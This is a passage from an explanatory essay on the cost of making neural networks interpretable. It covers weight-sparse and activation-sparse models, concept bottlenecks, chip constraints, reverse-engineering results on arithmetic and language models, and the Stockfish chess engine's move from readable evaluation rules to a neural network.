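Making the network larger helps up to a point. When Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of *nonzero* weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. But they had trouble keeping circuits readable with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest language models have thousands of times as many. They consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way and hope instead for readable models at the level of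 GPT-3, released in 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), still lists the loss of ability and the difficulty of scaling as limits of the method.

### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A circuit that can do a task by itself may not be what the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the circuits looked sensible. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was less.

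Drori then gave the search program a nonsense task, predicting the word "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The program found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units. Since there is no reason for a model to have learned the nonsense rule, the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

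Another test used sentences that mention two people and require a pronoun for the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people were of opposite sex. A circuit can get these right by finding the first person's sex, or by finding the second person's and choosing the opposite. Only the first method works when both people are of the same sex. The full model got 81% of the same-sex cases right, but many of the circuits got almost none right.

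Drori blames the search method, not sparse training, and used a harsher version of it than OpenAI did, setting removed units to zero instead of to their average. Drori estimates that using averages would have given circuits of about 100 units for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues had checked that deleting a circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task, which shows that the units matter but not that they play the same role in the full model as they do alone. The 16-fold reduction in size is therefore weaker evidence of readability than the successful prediction about long lists, which the researchers tested on the full model.

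### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without searching for circuits. They delete one weight from a complete model, run the model on a long text and record where its predictions change. A language model then reads the most affected passages and writes a short program that describes them. For one weight in OpenAI's coding model, the program tested for the words "import" and "from".

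The explanation has to pass several checks. Restoring the weight only at the positions the program picks out must recover at least 75% of the lost accuracy, and restoring it only at the other positions must recover no more than 25%. The program may pick out at most half of all positions, since otherwise a vague program could pass. The results must also hold across ten samples of text that were not used to write the program.

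| Model | Nonzero weights that pass one check on new text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse coding model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they share a design and training text. The sparse model has about twice as many explained weights as the other under the lenient test and over six times as many under the strict test. The explained fraction rises to roughly a quarter among the sparse models' most important weights.

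Even so, most of the nonzero weights have no explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the zeros are trivial to explain, so one can account for the great majority of a sparse model's weights. This is true, but explaining the zeros doesn't make the other weights easier to understand. A better reason for optimism is that their programs can refer only to a few neighbouring tokens, so a weight that matters whenever the text is about a person would fail the test even if its role were simple. But the programs describe only *when* a weight matters, so a reader would still have to work out what it does.

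### Limiting activity instead of connections

Setting weights to zero simplifies the connections between a model's parts. According to the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the advantage is certainty that each part interacts with few others, but this comes at a "terrible cost" in training. Another approach takes less compute. It keeps all the weights but allows only a few neurons to be active at a time, which makes it harder for one neuron to represent many concepts.

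In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer model on children's stories. For every token, the model keeps the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer and silences the rest. To test readability, they had another language model describe what the passages that activate a neuron have in common, then use that description to guess which of 20 new passages would also activate it. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted stories equally well and 50% for chance. A dense model with as many neurons reached only 67%, so most of the gain came from limiting activity rather than from width.

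The dense model of equal ability had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model needed eight times the width to be readable. The sparse model has to calculate all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, which takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token in each layer, but it can then skip the inactive ones. The dense layer needs about 0.5 million, so the sparse layer takes about four times as much computation. The ratio is lower for the whole model, because the attention layers are the same in both. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep predictions equally good.

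Korznikov and colleagues then did the reverse and trained a narrower dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. This is good evidence that narrow layers produce opacity, since a readable version of the calculation existed before the compression. It also suggests that people can get the readable version by using wider layers.

The model is still only partly readable. Every neuron has a connection to each of the 256 numbers that carry information between layers, and knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how the neurons produce a result together. The researchers found small groups of neurons, with a median size of 12, that almost reproduce individual predictions. In one group, neurons that respond to a hungry character and to a search for something led to the word "eat". But the researchers found these groups by deleting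 all the other neurons, so Drori's objection may apply here too.

At larger scale, limiting neuron activity can even save compute. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) added a small penalty for neuron activity when training language models. More than 99% of the neurons in the affected layers were inactive on a typical token, with almost no loss of performance. They also wrote software to skip the inactive neurons, which let models with billions of weights train up to 21.9% faster. If these models' neurons were as readable as those in the story model, the tax would be below 1.

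That condition is very uncertain, because Cetin and colleagues were trying to make models faster, not more readable. Korznikov and colleagues note that low activity does not guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, the active parts still respond to unrelated things. The result does show that a language model far larger than the story model can work with very few active neurons, so that requirement alone need not reduce capability much.

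### Sending information through named concepts

In a concept-bottleneck model, people choose a list of concepts in advance. The early layers estimate those concepts, and the final step has to base the answer on the estimates. In a medical version from 2020, a network first estimated findings such as bone spurs from a knee X-ray, and then calculated the severity of arthritis from them. A doctor could correct a finding and see the answer change.

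A language model needs many concepts. In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. It passes information through about 33,000 concepts with human-supplied labels and about 100,000 more that emerge in training. Another channel carries the information these concepts miss. Because the last step is a weighted sum, users can see how much each concept contributed to a token and can increase or reduce a concept's influence.

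Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B performs comparably to models trained on two to seven times as much data, and the company's chief executive has said it has about 90% of the ability of existing models. These figures imply a tax far below 100, but comparisons with other companies' models also reflect differences in data and design. Measuring the tax properly would require comparing Steerling-8B with a model trained in the same way but without the concepts.

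As with the image networks that compare parts of pictures, people can also follow only the model's final step, not the layers that supply it. If the model assigns a high value to a concept such as "legal language", the list of concepts doesn't explain what in the text produced that value. People must interpret the 100,000 concepts from training before using them, and the remaining channel can carry information that has no name. Steerling-8B is therefore evidence that a fairly large language model can have one readable stage with a moderate loss of efficiency. The weight-sparse models aim to make every stage readable, which may be why they are so much less efficient.

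### Whether the tax belongs to the chips

Some of the computation in weight-sparse training goes to multiplying zeros. Gao and colleagues explain in an appendix why current chips handle scattered weights badly. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the standard chip for AI, fetches weights from memory in rectangular blocks and passes each block to special circuits that multiply all of it at once. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs only about 60 trillion. If the few nonzero weights are scattered through the grid, nearly every block consists mostly of zeros, and the fast circuits spend nearly all their time multiplying zeros.

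A program can instead use the slower circuits and skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues found that this is worthwhile when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a chip would do a thousandth of the multiplications at about a sixteenth of the speed, making it at best about 60 times faster overall.

That helps more with running a finished model than with training one. OpenAI's method must compute how every weight would change, including those that are currently zero, to select which weights to keep after each adjustment. It also stores running averages for all of them. Storing fewer averages noticeably hurt training. Gao and colleagues think a program could search for new connections only occasionally instead of at every step, but they chose to work on other questions.

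In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this kind of dependence "the hardware lottery", meaning that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were once held back by unsuitable hardware. Hooker recalls that a Google project in 2012 used 16,000 conventional processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same with two such cores and four GPUs. Readable networks could now be where neural networks were before GPUs.

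Recent software partly supports this view. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu, 2026) presents SNACK, a network layer for ordinary GPUs that stores and computes with only the nonzero weights. With 90% of the weights at zero, a single large layer trained 3.7 times faster than a dense one and used 72% less memory. With 99% at zero, a complete GPT-2, an older language model, needed up to 40% less memory in training than with the usual method, which stores the zeros, and it predicted text equally well.

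These savings don't yet apply to the OpenAI experiment. SNACK calculates changes only for existing connections, so another method has to search for new ones. Its calculation method also works best when the chip processes one or a few examples at a time. Large developers train on many examples at once, which suits chips designed for dense networks because each block of weights they fetch is used for all the examples. Still, Badour and colleagues got these results on GPUs designed for dense networks, which suggests that handling zeros currently takes much more computing than necessary.

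Gao and colleagues doubt that even purpose-built chips could close the gap. Weights in a dense network can flow through the chip in orderly rows, but any weight in a sparse network might have to go to any arithmetic unit, and the wiring for that takes up space that a dense chip uses for calculation. The argument is sound, but they give no figure for the disadvantage that would remain, and a factor of 3 would be very different from a factor of 300.

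In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue that GPUs favour entangled models because they move huge amounts of data quickly between distant parts, which makes it practical to connect everything to everything. They propose a chip with slow, narrow links, which would force designers to keep calculations local and make each unit more capable. Units would mainly communicate with their neighbours, so the chip would avoid the any-to-any wiring that worries Gao and colleagues.

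The evidence for this is mostly analogy. Seet and colleagues point to decision trees and additive models, which keep variables separate and do well on small tables, and they claim only that local hardware could compete on smaller datasets. Their example of a working system with slow links is the brain, which they concede is hard to call interpretable. They also cite an experiment in which penalizing long connections made networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but the tasks were small. Nobody has yet shown that a language model would work well under such a restriction.

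Some opacity would also remain with better chips. In OpenAI's sparse models, the circuits for harder tasks still spread some concepts over several units, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be advantageous in itself. They also found that training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. If chips processed zeros more efficiently, the same compute could support wider networks, which might reduce this spreading, but training would still favour superposition whenever it led to slightly better predictions.

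## What reverse engineering finds inside trained networks

Weight-sparse models are readable because their developers used extra compute to make them so. Ordinary training rewards a network only for right answers, not for reaching them in an orderly way. If people could, with enough effort, understand ordinary networks after training, these networks would be opaque only because people hadn't yet done enough work, and developers would not need to change how they train. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability test this by reverse engineering, which means using a trained network's weights and activity to work out what procedure it follows.

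### A network that adds on a circle

The cleanest success involves addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. They gave the network over 220,000 weights and trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get almost all the others right.

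Nanda and colleagues recovered the procedure it had learned for adding *a* and *b*:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. It stores *a* as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It adds the two angles with the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). An angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero, so the wrapping happens automatically.
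3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
4. It does this for five values of *k* at once and adds up the scores.

With only one value of *k*, the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. The table shows the scores for 60 + 70, assuming all five values count equally.

| Value of *k* | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
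|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong answer, 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised its error measure by 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five values of *k* from the output made the network clearly worse. Removing everything else from the output reduced the error measure by 70%, so the part of the output that the algorithm doesn't explain was slightly harmful noise.

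Training penalised large weights but did not reward readability. Without that penalty or something similar, the networks only memorised their training examples. Training favoured the readable algorithm because it solved the task with smaller weights than a memorised table, so the penalty made this network easier to read. That counts against a simple version of the argument for opacity, in which tight limits always push a system towards tangled solutions. But most tasks may lack the compact mathematical structure that addition has.

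Related networks have similar but not identical internal mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a small diffusion model (an image-generating network) that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changes to the training settings produced different circuits for the same task. An account of one network is therefore a good first guess about a related one, but researchers still have to check it.

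### Many narrow rules

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models with 6 to 70 billion weights complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced each component's activity, one component at a time, with its activity on a different problem and recorded how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the components that affected the answer accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough.

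Many neurons combine to produce the answer 158, and none computes it alone. One responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each makes the right answer slightly more likely, and these effects add up. An automatic procedure sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems where that rule applies fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still solved most of them because other rules favoured the right answer.

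Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". As with a boosted model, people can read its parts but can't follow their combined effect. The labels are also approximate, since a neuron counts as an example of a rule when their patterns overlap by more than 60%. On average, more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push toward the right answer was weaker. Someone who knew every rule would therefore still need the exact strengths to predict an error.

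Networks use so many narrow rules partly because of the limits on what one neuron can compute. Suppose a neuron should respond whenever two digits add up to 5. It receives one amount for each digit and responds if the total passes a threshold. If it responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, for the same reason that an additive model can't represent two drugs that cancel out. A network has to work around this limit with intermediate units for particular combinations of digits, which makes its computation longer than the rule it carries out.

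The same neurons may also have a simpler description. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a generalised helix, a curve that winds around circles as it rises. They propose that the models add by rotating along it, much as the small network does. A neuron that responds to an angle on one of those circles would look like a rule about the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such wave patterns play a role but consider them only part of the mechanism. If the helix explains most of the rules, the mechanism has a shorter description than the bag of heuristics.

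Even a rough description of how a model works can predict its mistakes. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens produce a carry. The tens add up to 9, so they produce one only if the units do, which a model looking one digit ahead would miss. With random digits, this uncertainty arises for one pair in ten. With four numbers to add, the units can carry up to 3, so it arises three times in ten. Baeumel and colleagues found that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more, as this reasoning predicts.

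### One sum inside a commercial model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Superposition makes the model's individual neurons hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the layers of neurons using 30 million *features*, units that are rarely active and often match a concept people can name. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others in producing the next token. They then tested the resulting diagram by changing features in the original model.

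For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two main paths running in parallel:

- On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. A person can follow this easily, although schools don't teach addition this way.

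The feature for "6 + 9" was also active in text that contains no sum. One example was a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose volume number is the number of years since 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998. The company Goodfire reports similar reuse in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. It says the model finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Such reuse makes a model easier to understand because one explanation covers many behaviours.

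Some reasoning about facts also has readable steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. But the model also has a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. Almost every prompt they studied involved several mechanisms at once, some cooperating and some competing, so a correct account of one path may not explain the whole answer.

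### Turning networks into programs

An explanation in words may hide gaps, whereas a program either reproduces the network's answers or doesn't. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the step from network to program with a method called MIPS. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry information forward in a set of numbers called the hidden state. MIPS works as follows:

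1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's behaviour almost unchanged.
3. It checks whether the hidden states fall into clusters that correspond to bits or whole numbers.
4. It tabulates how each input changes those bits or numbers, looks for the shortest formula that fits the table, and writes the result as a Python program.

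In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which corresponded to two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The program extracted from the network was the standard method of adding with a carry, and Michaud and colleagues proved that it works for all binary numbers, including ones the network never saw.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It could extract programs for summing the last few numbers, recalling the number from several steps earlier and applying some simple laws of motion. It succeeded with addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and with a running total that wraps around at 3 but not at 4 to 8.

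Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. In some networks, the hidden states were close to a neat grid, but noise or curvature put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted. A person can often look at such a table and see the intended formula. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent, so it failed on the networks that found the most common digit in a list. Many attempts failed only narrowly, and all the networks had learned their tasks perfectly, so the score of 32 out of 62 measures the extraction tool more than the readability of the networks. Nanda and colleagues also deciphered another type of network by hand, on a task close to computing a total that wraps around.

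The second step of MIPS, which simplifies the weights, shows that a network can look more complicated than the computation it performs. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without this step wrote a program with five variables that start at values such as 198, −11 and 483 and get mixed together at every step. With it, MIPS wrote an equivalent program that stored the last five numbers and added them up. Michaud and colleagues suggest that networks usually end up with messy encodings because there are many more of those than simple ones, and later layers can decode either kind easily. This kind of opacity doesn't make a network more capable, and a change of coordinates removes it.

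These networks were tiny, with hidden states of at most 81 numbers, and the researchers already knew the answers to the tasks. No comparable tool turns a language model into a program, and succeeding on half of such simple tasks is no reason to expect one soon.

### Short proofs and unstructured residue

A program that matches a network on every test might still differ from it on other inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations of how networks work to prove that they reach at least a certain accuracy. The networks are one-layer, attention-only transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

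Anyone can prove the exact accuracy of such a network by running it on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64^4 runs, or about 16.8 million, and requires no understanding of how the network works. An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. An analyst could check that the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs receives more attention, and that copying each of the 64 numbers favours the right answer. These results could then be combined into a guarantee for every list.

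The shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee, with a proven accuracy below the true one. Because it doesn't check complete lists, it must assume that all the small deviations from the explanation occur together in the most harmful combination, even if no real list produces it. A more accurate explanation leaves smaller deviations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that faithful explanations led to both tighter guarantees and more efficient proofs. Proof length and tightness together therefore measure how well someone understands a network, without relying on anyone's feeling of insight.

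Gross and colleagues identify "structureless errors" as a key obstacle to keeping proofs short. These are what remains in a grid of weights after an analyst has described its pattern, and they follow no pattern anyone can find. Suppose the described pattern gives the right answer a lead of 10 points over the next-highest answer, and the residue adds 100 contributions of either +0.2 or −0.2 to that lead. If their signs are unrelated, the contributions largely cancel, and their total is typically about 2 in size. But a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for a total of −20, which would wipe out the lead. Ruling that out requires calculating the actual total for each input. Without a pattern there is no quick way to do this, so the proof becomes long again.

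The problem grows when a network multiplies several grids together. If an analyst knows each grid to within 10%, the product of four could be off by up to 46% and the product of ten by up to 159%. Gross and colleagues found this compounding even in one-layer networks, and they could not do much to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying.

They suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. In the example with 100 contributions, a total of −20 would be very improbable under such an estimate, so the lead would be considered safe. The Alignment Research Center's method of estimating a network's average output relies on similar reasoning. A typical-case estimate is enough to predict how often a system will fail in normal use, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for the rare input on which all the small errors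 push in the same direction.

The residue partly supports the argument for opacity, because it suggests that an exact account of a trained network may have to be long. But the network's ability may not depend on the residue, since deleting the equivalent residue in the 113-hour clock network improved performance.

### How far the methods reach on large models

Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, the diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The features reproduce the model imperfectly, so each diagram contains error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it uses, and leaves them unexplained. They conclude that a faithful description of a response apparently requires "an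 overwhelmingly large causal graph".

The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Each diagram explains a single output token. At two hours per diagram, explaining a 500-token answer would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

Showing that a mechanism is absent is even harder. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for the rhyming word before it started the line. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned with features that their tool missed. They warn that their method would be quite likely to miss computation that matters for safety.

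The state of the field in late 2026 is mixed. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They list incompleteness and scale among the open problems. Tools that extract features also produce duplicates, split one concept into several features, and can find different features when rerun from a different random start. The survey treats complete understanding as one of six research programmes. In another, which it calls pragmatic, researchers judge methods by whether they help with particular safety tasks.

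There is no single figure for the share of behaviour explained, because each study measures something different. Nikankin and colleagues report 96% for one narrow skill, on prompts that the model already gets right. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report 0.4% for single weights in a small ordinary language model, under a strict test. These results are compatible if a model combines some clear mechanisms for common skills with a very long tail of minor ones, each of which improves a few predictions. The model's ability would then depend partly on that tail, just as playing Go well depends partly on rules that no short instruction book can include.

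### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Lindsey's co-authors, has conjectured that models become harder to read, then easier, then harder again as they gain ability, according to a 2019 forum post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In this account, very simple models are easy to read, but somewhat stronger ones have only confused versions of the concepts their task requires. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisp and resemble those that people use. Beyond human ability, models would develop concepts that people lack.

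Some evidence supports the idea that models form crisper concepts as they become more capable. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses largely the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features it shares between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. A concept shared across languages is closer to what a person means by "large" than three separate word associations are. The reuse of addition features for journal volumes also supports this idea.

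This comparison covers two models and measures how general their features are, which is only one part of readability. A stronger model can have clearer concepts and still be harder to follow because it combines more of them. Similarly, the circuits in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models generally grew with more training. Newer models can also look more readable because researchers studied them with better tools.

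There is less evidence about the predicted fall. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model in 2024, and much stronger ones exist now, so its features reveal little about concepts beyond human ability. Board games have been the best place to look, because programs have long played them better than people. Researchers have extracted some concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that human experts could learn. If that works in general, unfamiliar concepts would call for harder study but would not permanently limit readability.

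### Unreadable or unread

The successes show that a network can seem opaque simply because nobody has analyzed it properly yet. The clock network looked like 220,000 arbitrary numbers until someone examined it in terms of waves, and the program for summing five numbers looked like nonsense until MIPS changed the coordinates. But researchers mostly publish the cases that work, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own examples a biased sample. The successes are also concentrated in arithmetic and simple facts, where people knew in advance what a good explanation would look like.

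The human labor needed to reverse engineer large models is an obstacle today, but automation could reduce it. Programs already label features and search for circuits, and Barez and colleagues include automated interpretability among their six research programmes. People can't spend a thousand hours on each answer, but many AI systems working in parallel might be able to. These systems would still have to present their results in a form that people could check.

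Automation would not help if the long tail has no shorter description. It would then matter how much ability the tail provides. If it is mostly noise, as in the clock network, people could discard it and keep a readable program that performs as well as the original. If it consists of millions of small skills, discarding it would weaken the model, and keeping it would require an account too long for anyone to take in as a whole, though people could perhaps look up individual parts.

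Researchers could measure this by running a language model with only its explained parts and finding how much training compute an ordinary model needs to match its performance. If the explained parts performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, the unexplained parts would account for a tenfold difference. Repeating the measurement as tools improve would show whether the difference shrinks towards nothing or levels off. Only levelling off would suggest that part of the model's ability has no readable form, and a better tool might still overturn that conclusion.

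## Chess engines as a test at equal computing time

A test in chess comes close to this measurement. For years, one of the strongest chess programs evaluated positions using rules that people had written and could read. In 2020, its developers replaced those rules with a trained network in a test version, kept the rest of the program the same, and ran 100,000 games between the two versions with equal time. A program that takes longer to evaluate each position has less time to look ahead, so the results reflect how much compute the network uses as well as how accurate it is.

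Chess players measure strength in the Elo points that TabArena borrowed. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, and a player who is *D* points ahead of an opponent has

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 250 points gives 81%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players in the same pool.

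### Search and evaluation

A chess program, or engine, has two main parts. The *search* tries out sequences of moves by both sides. It can't reach the end of the game in most positions, so it stops after some number of moves, and the *evaluation* scores each position where the search stopped. The search then works backwards from those scores to find the best move.

Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers have developed since 2008, uses alpha-beta search, which skips lines that can't affect the decision. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps the game level, and one reply to the next candidate wins a rook for the opponent. That reply rules out the candidate, so the engine skips the other replies. As with exhaustive search, anyone who knows the method can explain why the engine prefers one move to another, given the scores.

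Until 2020, people could also see how the engine arrived at its scores. Experts had written the evaluation as a function of chess concepts such as material, king safety and pawn structure. A reader could see, for instance, that White was ahead because of an extra pawn and a well-placed rook, despite an exposed king. The volunteers tuned these terms with Fishtest, a system that plays thousands of games between versions of the engine. The hand-written evaluation was therefore a serious baseline, since people had spent years improving it with the same test they later used to judge the network.

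### A network small enough to search with

An ordinary neural network would be far too slow to run on millions of positions per move. In 2018, Yu Nasu solved this problem for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a design called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). Programmers then adapted it to Stockfish.

As Näf explains in *NNUE*, each input to the network represents a king's square, another piece and that piece's square, such as "white king on g1, black knight on f4". There are 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece (five for each colour) and 64 squares for that piece, which makes 40,960 inputs for each side's king. At most 30 of them are 1 at any time and the rest are 0, because a board holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

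The first layer turns these inputs into 256 numbers for each side. Because every input is 0 or 1, the program only has to add up a stored column of 256 weights for each piece on the board. With 30 pieces and two sides, that takes 15,360 additions. When a knight moves to an empty square, only one input per side switches off and one switches on, so the program can keep the old totals, subtract one column and add another. This takes 1,024 operations for both sides, a fifteenth of the work. A king's move takes more work because it changes all the inputs for that side. A few much smaller layers, which *Stockfish NNUE* describes, then turn the 512 numbers into a score.

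The design uses more memory to save computing time. Its first layer has more than 10 million weights, but no position uses more than about 15,000 of them.

The network learned from millions of positions that an earlier version of Stockfish had scored by searching to a moderate depth with the hand-written evaluation. It thus learned to estimate, without searching, the score that the readable rules would give after a search several moves deep. This is how it could become better than those rules at evaluating positions.

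### What the network gained

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) reports two tests of the new evaluation against the old one. Both versions used the same search.

| Time for each player | Games | Network won | Drawn | Network lost | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 60,000 | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | 93 |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move, on eight threads | 40,000 | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | 89 |

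In the first test, the network scored 63.0%, counting each draw as half a win, which equals a lead of 93 points under the formula. The margin of error is about 2 points in each test.

The network won even though it was slower. According to a copy of the project's documentation in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, an engine with NNUE typically examines about half as many positions per second as one without it. To gain any points, the network had to evaluate positions well enough to more than make up for the lost search.

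Stockfish 12, the first official release with the network, followed in September 2020. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put it about 130 Elo points ahead of its predecessor, a figure that includes gains from other improvements.

The gap seems to be larger for engines whose readable rules are less refined. In the forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, Eetu Rantala announced that the hobby engine Ratsu gained 331 points in games against its previous version when a network replaced its hand-written evaluation. The release may contain other changes, but the contrast with Stockfish's 93 points suggests that much of the measured gap depends on how much work people put into the readable rules.

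These tests give the engines equal computing time and measure the difference in strength. The interpretability tax in compute would be how many times as much computing time the readable version needs to play equally well. If each doubling of time were worth 50 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 93-point gap would correspond to a tax of about 3.6, and a 250-point gap to a tax of 32.

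### Why the readable rules disappeared

Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation for a while because it was fast. In August 2020 the engine became a hybrid that used the network when material was fairly balanced and the hand-written evaluation when one side was far ahead. A rough score is good enough in a lopsided position, and the time saved can go into searching other lines. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that this change made the engine up to 10% faster and gained it about 20 points.

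That advantage shrank as the network improved. In 2023 the developers deleted the old evaluation, as Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains. They considered it "probably the best of its class", but it made up roughly a quarter of the engine's code and added only about 2 points. In one of three tests of 100,000 games each, the version without it won 24,916 games and lost 25,592. The developers accepted this small loss so that they would have much less code to maintain. By then, according to *SF wiki exploration*, an engine that relied on the old rules alone would have been about 250 points weaker.

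Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the hand-written rules, used a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to judge. This fast network replaced the readable rules in the only task they were still used for. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, dropped the smaller network too, because it had misjudged some positions.

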